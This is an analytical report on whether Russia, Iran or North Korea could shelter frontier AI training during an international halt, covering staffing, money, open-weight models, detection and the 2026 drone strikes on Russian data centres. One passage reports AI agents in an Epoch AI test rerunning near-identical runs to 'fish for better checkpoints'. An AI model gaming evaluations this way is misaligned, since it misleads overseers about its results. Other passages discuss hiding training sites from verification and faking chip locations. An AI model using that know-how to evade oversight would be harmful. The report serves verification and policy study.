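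Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant are one clear Cold War case of Western engineers who built careers in a hostile state. The two American electrical engineers had spied for Moscow, and they fled in 1950 as the FBI closed in on Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg’s Lesser Known Associates*, describes how they led 30 engineers in Prague in building a computer that aimed anti-aircraft guns, then moved to Leningrad, where the Soviet government gave them a secret laboratory and let them choose their own staff. In 1962 they persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to build a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. Sarant became its second in command, with more than 20,000 researchers under him.

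The Soviet Union paid Sarant and Barr well. Sarant earned 700 roubles a month, while a deputy minister earned 550, according to Kuchment's *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*. But they lived under false names, and Barr's wife did not learn that he was American until 20 years after their wedding. They also depended on one patron, Khrushchev. Within months of his fall in 1964, their enemies had Sarant dismissed from Zelenograd, and the two men feared prison.

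So a few foreigners can be very useful to a state that backs them. But Barr and Sarant were convinced communists who faced arrest at home. Kuchment, writing in 1985, knew of virtually no other Western scientists or engineers who had moved to work on Soviet military research.

### What would recruits risk and gain?

The legal risk is the easiest to document. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in Pyongyang in 2019, and a US judge sentenced him to more than five years in prison for breaching sanctions law. Building a laboratory would be a much larger breach. A researcher who joined a haven could expect governments to freeze any foreign savings and shares within their reach, and would risk arrest on every trip to a country with an extradition treaty.

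The host government could also endanger researchers. A 2026 opinion article in The Moscow Times says that Russia regularly prosecutes scientists for treason over normal work such as publishing abroad or cooperating with foreign colleagues. In 2024, a Russian court sentenced Alexander Shiplyuk, the head of a Novosibirsk research institute that worked on hypersonic flight, to 15 years in prison. A foreign AI researcher with contacts in California would be an obvious suspect. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026), a new Russian law also puts domestic AI models under state control, so newcomers could soon lose control of their model.

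Foreign enemies are also a danger to researchers. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, some of them at home. Nobody has killed AI researchers for their work, but a government that saw a forbidden training run as a threat to human survival might consider it.

Russia has also attracted few Westerners of any profession. Since 2024 it has offered a special visa to foreigners who share its "traditional spiritual and moral values". It issued 1,112 of these visas in 2025, only 105 of them to Americans, according to Meduza's *Russia issued over 1,000 visas in 2025 to foreigners* (2026). The Insider's *Moral migrants, bitter arrivals* reports that arrivals under Russia's separate programme for resettling compatriots from abroad fell to a record low that year, and that many newcomers faced humiliating treatment. An AI project would presumably treat its staff better, but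 their families would still have to live in Russia.

High pay could make up for some of this. Hiring 100 people at $1 million a year each for the 900 days of the slow run would cost a haven about $250 million, or a seventh of the cost of the site. At $5 million a year each, they would cost $1.2 billion, more than the chips would cost at legal prices. Even that might not tempt the best researchers, since Meta reportedly offered a few of them over $100 million each in 2025. Money is also worth less to someone who can't easily spend it abroad. If AI systems could do much of the work, the project could hire fewer people and pay each of them more.

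Some researchers might care more about continuing their work than about pay. They might believe that AI would soon cure diseases, or that somebody else would break the rules first. Fines and frozen assets would be less likely to deter researchers with these motives.

The most likely recruits are Russians and Iranians who already work abroad, because they speak the language, have family in the country and would give up less by moving there than other researchers would. A halt could even push some of them home, since a foreigner on an American H-1B work visa who loses a job usually has 60 days to find another employer or leave. If laboratories dismissed their training teams because of a halt, some of the world's most experienced researchers might have to return to Russia or Iran without having chosen to defy it. Governments could prevent this cheaply by extending the visas and paying laboratories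 to keep people on safety work.

But these emigrants would have other choices. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* describes how Western limits on research with military uses are pushing Russian scientists towards China, and how one young physicist left Novosibirsk for Israel. If a halt meant they couldn't work in any richer or safer country, a sanctioned state might attract a few dozen over several years. Several hundred seems unlikely, unless a whole team decided to leave together.

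### Could the state pay?

Investors are scarce in all three states. Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, when OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Recorded Future cites a forecast that all Iranian start-ups together would raise $28 million in 2025. A foreign investor would face sanctions and have no obvious way to sell a stake later. A haven would therefore need state funding, and AI would have to compete for it with the state's other priorities.

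The table compares some public sums with the cost of two sites, one with 32,000 H100s for the slow run (about $1.8 billion) and one with 320,000 for the 90-day run ($18 billion).

| Source of money | Amount | Share of the slow site | Share of the 90-day site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: federal spending on microelectronics, 2026–2028 | $3.26 billion | 181% | 18% |
| Iran: AI development, March 2024 to March 2025 | About $100 million | 6% | 0.6% |
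| North Korea: stolen cryptocurrency, January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | 92% | 9% |

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced 250 billion roubles over three years for Russia's chip industry, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* (2026). The article also reports that the United States invested almost $14 billion in chip manufacturing in 2024 alone, and China $50 billion. A haven would have to take the Russian money from factories whose customers include the arms industry. The full sum would cover the slow site even if grey-market prices raised the cost to $2.4 billion, but it would leave less than $1 billion for experiments, salaries and spare parts.

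These sums are small compared with the cost of the war. Russia's 2026 budget allots about 12.9 trillion roubles to defence, so 250 billion is roughly a week of military spending. The slow site would cost about four days of it. Sber could pay for that site without the federal budget, using about a month of its profit, which was 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024. But Sber's largest shareholder is the state, which receives half of the dividends and needs them. The 90-day site would cost nearly a year of Sber's profit.

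So Russia could afford the slow run if Putin wanted it badly enough. Money for it would compete with soldiers' pay, drones, air defence and the repair of bombed refineries. A general could more easily judge what another thousand drones would do than what an AI project would deliver in three years.

Published figures for Iran's AI budget range from $50 million to about $100 million, and it is unclear whether they overlap. In January 2025 the National Development Fund, which is separate from the government budget, agreed to add $15.6 million for projects in universities and research centres and $100 million in loans. Recorded Future puts the AI budgets of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at $1.2 billion and $2 billion. Iran's roadmap includes an aspiration, set before the war, to invest $8 billion in AI. To pay for the slow site, Iran would have to put AI ahead of rebuilding power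 stations and oil terminals.

North Korea's thefts in one year look almost large enough to buy the slow site, but a project that must pay suppliers for two and a half years can't depend on them staying that high. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, after $1.19 billion in 2024, and includes only thefts that its members attribute to North Korea with high certainty. A single attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February accounted for $1.4 billion of the 2025 total. All the other thefts in those nine months came to about $250 million.

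The thieves also can't spend everything they steal. They have to convert most of it into ordinary money, and along the way exchanges freeze some of it and middlemen take a share of the rest. If they lost a third this way, $1.1 billion would remain. North Korea can avoid part of this loss by paying suppliers directly in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar. The monitoring team found that North Korean officials already use them in deals for military equipment and copper, and a chip smuggler might accept them too.

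According to the team, the stolen money goes mainly to nuclear weapons and missiles. These already protect Kim Jong Un, whereas an AI project might never do so. The laundering also relies heavily on China, where the team found North Koreans had used at least 15 banks. If Beijing had joined a halt, it could cut off much of the money as well as the chips.

### Would builders trust the host?

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev argues that more money would not solve the problem, because people build ambitious companies only where they can expect to keep them. That takes secure property, independent courts and some political competition, and Russia lacks all three. He quotes Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, who said "You want the milk without the cow" at a conference in St Petersburg in 2016.

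Kiselev's evidence from Russia is that successful founders now build their companies abroad. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, runs the data-centre company Nebius from the Netherlands and has a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft. Former employees of the Russian online bank Tinkoff have built the digital bank Plata in Latin America. In Russia itself, shares in the social-media company VK have lost more than 80 per cent of their value in five years, despite state support and little competition.

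Kiselev presents Iran as a warning of what comes next. Its technology companies boomed in the 2010s, when sanctions kept out foreign rivals and local versions of Amazon and Uber took their place. Then, he writes, members of the elite took over the businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. He doesn't name the companies, so it is hard to check how many there were or how the owners lost them. But a relocated AI company could face the same risk. It too would have a market without foreign rivals, and each successful training run would make it more valuable to the elite.

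China is the main difficulty for this argument. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, it has no political competition, and its government cracked down on Alibaba and other technology companies from 2020. Yet it has the best AI laboratories outside the United States, and Kiselev himself names DeepSeek beside ChatGPT as a force in the world economy. A country must therefore be able to partly overcome insecure property rights with a huge market, plenty of engineers and officials who usually let founders get rich. Russia has fewer engineers and a much smaller market than China, and Iran trails Russia on both.

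The other reply is that a state-run project does not need founders or investors. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and launched the first satellite in 1957. It did both without private property or independent courts, and some of its leading rocket engineers had been prisoners. The state chose a few goals, provided whatever they required and let managers such as Igor Kurchatov run the work. Spies also saved it time by supplying an American bomb design.

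Microelectronics went less well, even though generals backed it and Barr and Sarant led it. Asia Times (2022) says that Zelenograd soon failed in its mission and that the failure still affects Russia, but Usdin credits Zelenograd with rapid early advances, mainly for the military. Kuchment notes that the Soviet Union had bombs and spacecraft but had trouble organising research and manufacturing products. It was much better at building a few very expensive things to a known design than at getting thousands of factories to improve a product every year.

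Frontier training in a race resembles the chip industry because the methods and hardware keep changing. Under a halt, a slow run that copied a 2026 model would be more like building the atomic bomb, because a state willing to pay would be producing one large object from a design that others had already proved. Kiselev's argument therefore applies most strongly to a company considering a move to Moscow, and much less to Sber continuing its work with state money.

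But even a state project has to keep its people. Soviet physicists could not leave the country, whereas Sber's engineers can still fly to Yerevan or Belgrade. Russia could restrict AI researchers' foreign travel, as it already does for people with access to state secrets. That would keep its own engineers at work, but few foreigners would want to join a project they could not leave.

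## Could a host build on existing models instead?

A host short of chips and experienced staff could start from an existing model, either by downloading an open-weight one or by getting one from a relocating team. This is the strongest case that a weak host could matter, because others have already done and paid for most of the computing.

### How good are the models anyone can download?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index. It matches each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

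Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October scored about the same in cybersecurity as closed models from six or seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide.

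If a halt stopped the leading laboratories tomorrow, a haven with a copy of Kimi would be three to ten months behind the best publicly released models. GigaChat 4 seems to be 12 to 16 months behind, so even its developer, Sber, might gain from switching to Kimi. Iran and North Korea, which have trained nothing comparable, would gain far more. A team that brought an unreleased model from a leading laboratory could put its host ahead of every publicly released model.

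Storing such a model is easy. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes in 8-bit form and would just fit in the memory of 16 H100s. Running it for many users takes much more hardware. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

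### What does further training add, and what does it cost?

A developer can continue the main stage of a model's training on new text to teach it another language or a specialised subject. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of Sber's target for GigaChat 4, would take 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 210 H100s could perform in 90 days. Much less training can change how a model behaves, for example by making it stop refusing dangerous requests.

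Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 base model into R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 147,000 H800-hours, or about 5 per cent of the chip time used to train V3. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI research agents, lists a reinforcement-learning run on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba at 20,864 H100-hours. A cluster of 320 H100s could finish that run in under three days, and renting them for that long would cost between $30,000 and $60,000.

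These amounts are enough to improve a model but not to overtake the leaders, who now use far more compute at this stage. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as the earlier training. Half of Grok 4's estimated total is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s, perhaps all the AI computing power in Russia, would take four years to do that much computation.

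### How Russia uses foreign models

Russia already has plenty of practice adapting other countries' models. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russian developers adapt Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. According to The Russia Program, the online bank T-Bank built its models on Qwen 2.5 and then Qwen 3, and says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training from scratch.

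In 2025, Yandex also used Qwen's weights as the starting point for the larger version of its YandexGPT 5 model. The Russia Program says some Sber models are reportedly based on Chinese ones too, and that Russian companies cannot train large language models from scratch. The checkpoints Sber has published for its latest flagship models are strong evidence against both claims, at least for those models.

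Most of this work is meant to produce a model that is good at Russian, runs a bank's customer service or fits in a drone. It shows that Russian engineers can adapt a foreign model cheaply, but it is weak evidence that they could improve one beyond its original developer's best model.

### How quickly does training get cheaper?

A haven could also wait for better methods. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

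compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. Around 1,200 H100s could do that in 90 days. GigaChat 4 took slightly more compute, so Russia has already worked at this scale.

The answer depends heavily on r, and estimates of it differ widely. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled one estimate for running models with three for training them and got a central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got central estimates between fourfold and eightfold from two generations of Llama models,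 but one of its confidence intervals runs from no gain to tenfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute for a 10^26 FLOP result after three years | H100s for 90 days | Years until a 10^27 FLOP result takes no more than GigaChat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9,500 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's central figure | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2,100 | 6 |
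| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 3 |

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an even faster rate, with the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falling 13-fold a year. That is the price of running a model, which also reflects cheaper hardware and smaller models, so the figure doesn't belong in this formula. But it suggests that a haven's few chips could do more useful work each year, as long as others kept publishing better models to run on them.

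The 1,200 H100s would cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is also a poor target. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches a leading model from September 2026, is almost certainly better than anything a developer could have made with that much compute in 2025. A state that downloads Kimi today would gain little by spending three years to match an older model.

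Reductions in the compute needed for training matter more for results at the 2026 frontier and beyond. A Russian project that controlled 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, the project could match a 10^27 FLOP result after a little over three years. After about six years and four months, the same result would take less than 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty bans training runs. The treaty's limit would then no longer prevent it, unless governments had lowered the limit or slowed the search for better methods.

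### Who would find the better methods?

The estimates of r come from years when thousands of researchers looked for improvements and laboratories kept increasing their compute. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would stop most of that research and compute growth, so a haven would have to find the improvements itself.

Tadepalli's model gives a rough estimate of the difference this would make. On his central estimate, each doubling of the total research effort to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Research effort has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, so that total equals only about 14 months of work at the current rate. If a haven had 200 of the world's 10,000 most relevant researchers, they would add about 5 per cent to the total in three years, and efficiency would improve by 5 to 6 per cent instead of 27-fold.

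That is probably too pessimistic. Researchers in large groups often duplicate each other's work, so a small team loses less than its size suggests. If doubling the number of researchers increased useful output by only about 40 per cent, the same 200 people would improve efficiency by around 40 per cent in three years. Newcomers could also bring unpublished methods from their old laboratories, but the haven would gain from this only once. Neither adjustment would bring the haven close to a threefold gain every year.

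Evidence also suggests that much past progress depended on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Those improvements and others from the literature explained a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

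Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The models they trained had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their results for large models are extrapolations.

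The difficulty for a haven is recognising such methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but is four times as efficient at 10^25. A team that could run only small tests might discard it. Sber can run tests well above 10^20 FLOP, but not many at 10^25.

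The threefold trend therefore depends mainly on research in the rest of the world. If a halt banned large training runs but left universities free to publish better methods, a haven could read their papers. If the halt also restricted that research, as the draft treaty does, the trend would probably slow a great deal.

### Could AI systems do the research?

A haven short of researchers might use AI agents instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, blocked their internet access and asked them to beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

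GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent according to Owen's (2026) full report of the same name, which Owen and Bye's summary describes as no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's reasoning described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A haven with few senior researchers would have trouble catching this.

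The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Neither model fully matched it, and Fable 5.1 abandoned an attempt to rebuild it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on a par with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index at its release. The best model a haven could download for AI research may therefore struggle even to reproduce a known technique.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' human authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested ideas on tiny datasets, stuck with failing approaches and used less than half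 of their model budget. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

Agents do better when they have a numerical measure to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents beat human experts, including at speeding up the training of a small language model. This is close to what a haven would want, since it could use an agent to reduce the cost of a known training recipe. OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, Sol worked from a fairly vague instruction, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 does not mention this.

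All these results could soon be out of date. Tadepalli cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR reports in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A halt would leave a haven with the models it already had, so the date of the halt matters. An open-weight model from late 2027 might be a much better researcher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

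The worst case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli's simulations produced one in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this is not a probability. In his model, having fewer chips slows an explosion but does not affect whether it happens. That would make even a small haven dangerous, but the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would be a haven's scarcest resource.

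### Could several small sites replace one large one?

Russia's AI chips belong to several owners in different places, and its grid could supply ten sites of 5 MW more easily than one of 50 MW. Chips that train a model together ordinarily exchange results after every step, which is very slow over long distances. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In the original tests, with eight groups and small models, it cut communication by a factor of 500 without making the models worse.

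The American company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent about 83 per cent of the time computing, a rate at which a run that needs 90 days of computing would take 108 days. But training INTELLECT-1 took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet and released in March 2026, took nearly 5 × 10^23, about a tenth as much as GigaChat 4.

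Larger training runs can also span several sites if fast private lines connect them. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres in 2023. A state that controls its own long-distance cables could probably connect a few big sites this way, though it would need expensive network equipment and engineers who understand it.

Very small sites are much less practical. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2,000 groups of 16 H100s, each with its own power supply, maintenance and risk of a leak. Each group has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, while the full training state of a model like GigaChat 4 may take up 10 terabytes. The developer would have to train a smaller model or split each copy between sites, which would again require fast connections.

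Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because chips can generate attempts separately and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming.

Russia could link sites to combine its scattered chips into one usable cluster, though work on it would take perhaps a fifth longer. Linking them would not add any chips, and Iran and North Korea have no known large clusters to link.

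## Could a sheltered project survive detection and attack?

Spreading a project across several small sites would also make it harder to find. That matters because the slow run on 32,000 H100s takes 900 days, and every month gives foreign governments another chance to discover it. If p is the chance that they do so in any one month, then

chance of staying hidden for n months = (1 − p)^n

If a project has a 5 per cent chance of being detected each month, it has a 21 per cent chance of staying hidden for 30 months and an 86 per cent chance of staying hidden for three. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the monthly risk would be higher for the 90-day run because it takes ten times as many chips as the 30-month run. A host that uses fewer chips has to keep the project secret, or defend the site, for longer.

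### What gives a training site away?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that outsiders would probably notice 100,000 H100s in one place, but that a state could hide a group of 5,000. The smaller group needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres around the world can already draw more than 10 MW. They also warn that a state could train one model across 20 such groups, and think a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more than using a single site.

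The table extends their reasoning to the sizes that matter for a haven. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Sign | 320,000 H100s | 32,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 320 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Strong: needs as much as a city | Moderate: could pass for a factory or mining farm | Weak | None |
| Heat and cooling | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Construction | Strong | Moderate; weak if the host converts an old site | Weak | None |
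| Chip purchases | Strong | Strong, unless spread over years | Moderate | Weak: an ordinary order |
| Staff | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

How easily a project could be detected also depends on the country. In Russia, the slow run's 45 to 67 MW would be 1 to 1.5 per cent of what data centres and mining farms may already draw. In North Korea, it would be about 2 per cent of the country's electricity, and foreign analysts studying satellite images would have few similar buildings to confuse the site with.

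Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large site needs rows of fans or chillers that satellites can photograph. But the pictures don't show what the chips are doing, or even how many there are. Even for Huawei's Horinger site, which is no secret, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate is about four times the low end. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which may look distinctive, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could disguise it. They also note that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a haven that could get chips three years newer would need only a quarter of the power for the same work.

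For these reasons they would rather track chips than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, while most data centres have nothing to do with AI. Monitors could also roughly locate new chips by timing their replies to signals from servers in known places, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. This would do little about the chips already in Russia. An owner could fake a newer chip's location by extracting its secret key. If the owner disconnected the chip instead, monitors would know that something was wrong but not where to look.

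Detection through people depends less on a project's size than any other method. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews would probably work, though a haven would not allow interviews. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona. Researchers' silence can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a hundred well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to Moscow, intelligence agencies would notice long before the first chip arrived. But Sber's engineers already work in Russia, so they could start a secret training run without relocating.

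### The October 2026 strikes

The locations of the Russian data centres that Ukraine attacked in October 2026 were public, so Ukraine did not have to search for them. It was also public knowledge that some of them held supercomputers for training AI.

Russia had begun attacking Ukrainian data centres in September. Antoniuk reports that a strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). Meduza reports that by 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, and that its Defence Ministry called the campaign "a forced digital detox" (*Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’*, 2026). Moscow claimed the centres supported Ukraine's army.

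| Date | Site | What was there | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region (Yandex) | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov supercomputers | Fire; complete shutdown |
| Night of 8–9 October | Kaluga (Yandex) | Yandex's largest data centre | Several modules out of action |
| Night of 10–11 October | Vladimir (Yandex) | Galushkin supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region (Sber) | Unfinished data centre, due to house a supercomputer in 2027 | Photographs suggest damage to the building |

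Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four nights. It had attacked Russian industry for months, but these were the campaign's first strikes on data centres, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that drones also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte.

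At Balakovo, Sber confirmed the attack but said all its services were running normally. The site is close to a hydroelectric plant and the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. Neither plant reported damage, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The regional governor said the attack on the city killed one person and damaged several blocks of flats, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

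The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 MW, roughly twice what the slow run needs. According to The Moscow Times, the sites hit in October made up about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. That share presumably excludes mining farms, since 115 MW is less than 3 per cent of the 4,325 MW in Opadchy's count. Most services were back by mid-November, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex restored about 97 per cent of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes and lost the rest permanently.

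A project that rented space from Yandex would have had little contractual protection. Two days after the first strike, the company changed its terms of service so that it is not liable when drones stop it from meeting its contracts.

### Were the training machines damaged?

The first assessments were pessimistic. All four computing specialists interviewed by T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) explains their reasoning. Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air. In a fire, the fans can draw in soot, which conducts electricity and can bridge the closely spaced lines on a circuit board and burn it out. Smoke also corrodes the contacts. According to the article, cleaning could take months and replacing the chips could take years.

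Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them out of their old locations. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that they would go back to training language models. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying "once brought back online", so the machines were still off 18 days after the first strike.

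Yandex knows the state of its hardware, but it has customers and investors to reassure. The specialists had no such motive, but they were reasoning from the cooling design and the fires. Moving all three machines suggests that most of the equipment was worth saving, though there could still be damage that would appear only when the chips ran at full load. Ukraine most likely stopped Yandex's training for weeks or months and destroyed few chips.

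The supercomputers were also a small part of what Ukraine hit. Their roughly 3,800 A100s would draw perhaps 4 of the 115 MW. Sber's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow, and six weeks after the attack on Balakovo, Sber released GigaChat 4, the product of Russia's largest known training run.

### Why did Ukraine do it?

President Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia was still attacking Ukrainian data centres. Reuters wrote that the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of Balakovo fits both explanations equally well, since it was Russia's largest data centre and belonged to its largest bank. Nothing Zelensky said suggests that Ukraine was trying to stop a dangerous AI model.

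The effects were widest among ordinary users. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes people who could not access their money in Yandex Pay, taxi apps that failed as far away as Kyrgyzstan, and problems with glucose-monitoring services for people with diabetes. According to 24 Kanal, Zelensky later told the British newspaper The Sun that Ukraine had suffered less from such attacks because it had decentralised its networks in time, while Russia's were too centralised.

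That advice is only partly right for a haven. Yandex's supercomputers were already in two towns about 200 km apart, and Ukraine attacked both within four nights. Dispersal protects a project if the attacker has too few weapons or doesn't know where all the sites are. Long-range drones are cheap enough that keeping the locations secret matters more. Ukraine's FP-1 costs about $55,000, so 300 of them would cost less than 1 per cent of the slow run's $1.8 billion site.

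### Can a host defend or bury a site?

Videos show people or automatic turrets at Yandex's sites firing small arms at the drones. But according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026), Russia can provide layered air defence against drones only around Moscow, and defences at a single site can't stop a mass attack. The Kremlin could overrule Moscow's grid companies to connect a favoured project there. The project would then have Russia's best air defence but depend on some of the country's most crowded power lines.

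Siberia is farther from Ukraine but still within reach. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries parked near the Belaya air base in the Irkutsk region, more than 4,000 km from the front. Bratsk, with its dam and cryptocurrency-mining farms, is in the same region.

A relocated company could also lose its independence if its defences are weak. Reuters reports that a decree Putin signed in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

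Russia's other response is to build underground. In October the Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations that include putting strategically important data centres underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). A week later, Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) reported that Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, plans underground data centres and is discussing one with the mining company Nornickel.

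The main difficulty with a bunker is removing heat. To carry away 45 to 67 MW, a site would have to warm between 1.1 and 1.6 cubic metres of water by 10°C every second. The Soviet Union ran three plutonium-production reactors inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, each giving off many times as much heat as the slow run would, and cooled them with water from the Yenisei river.

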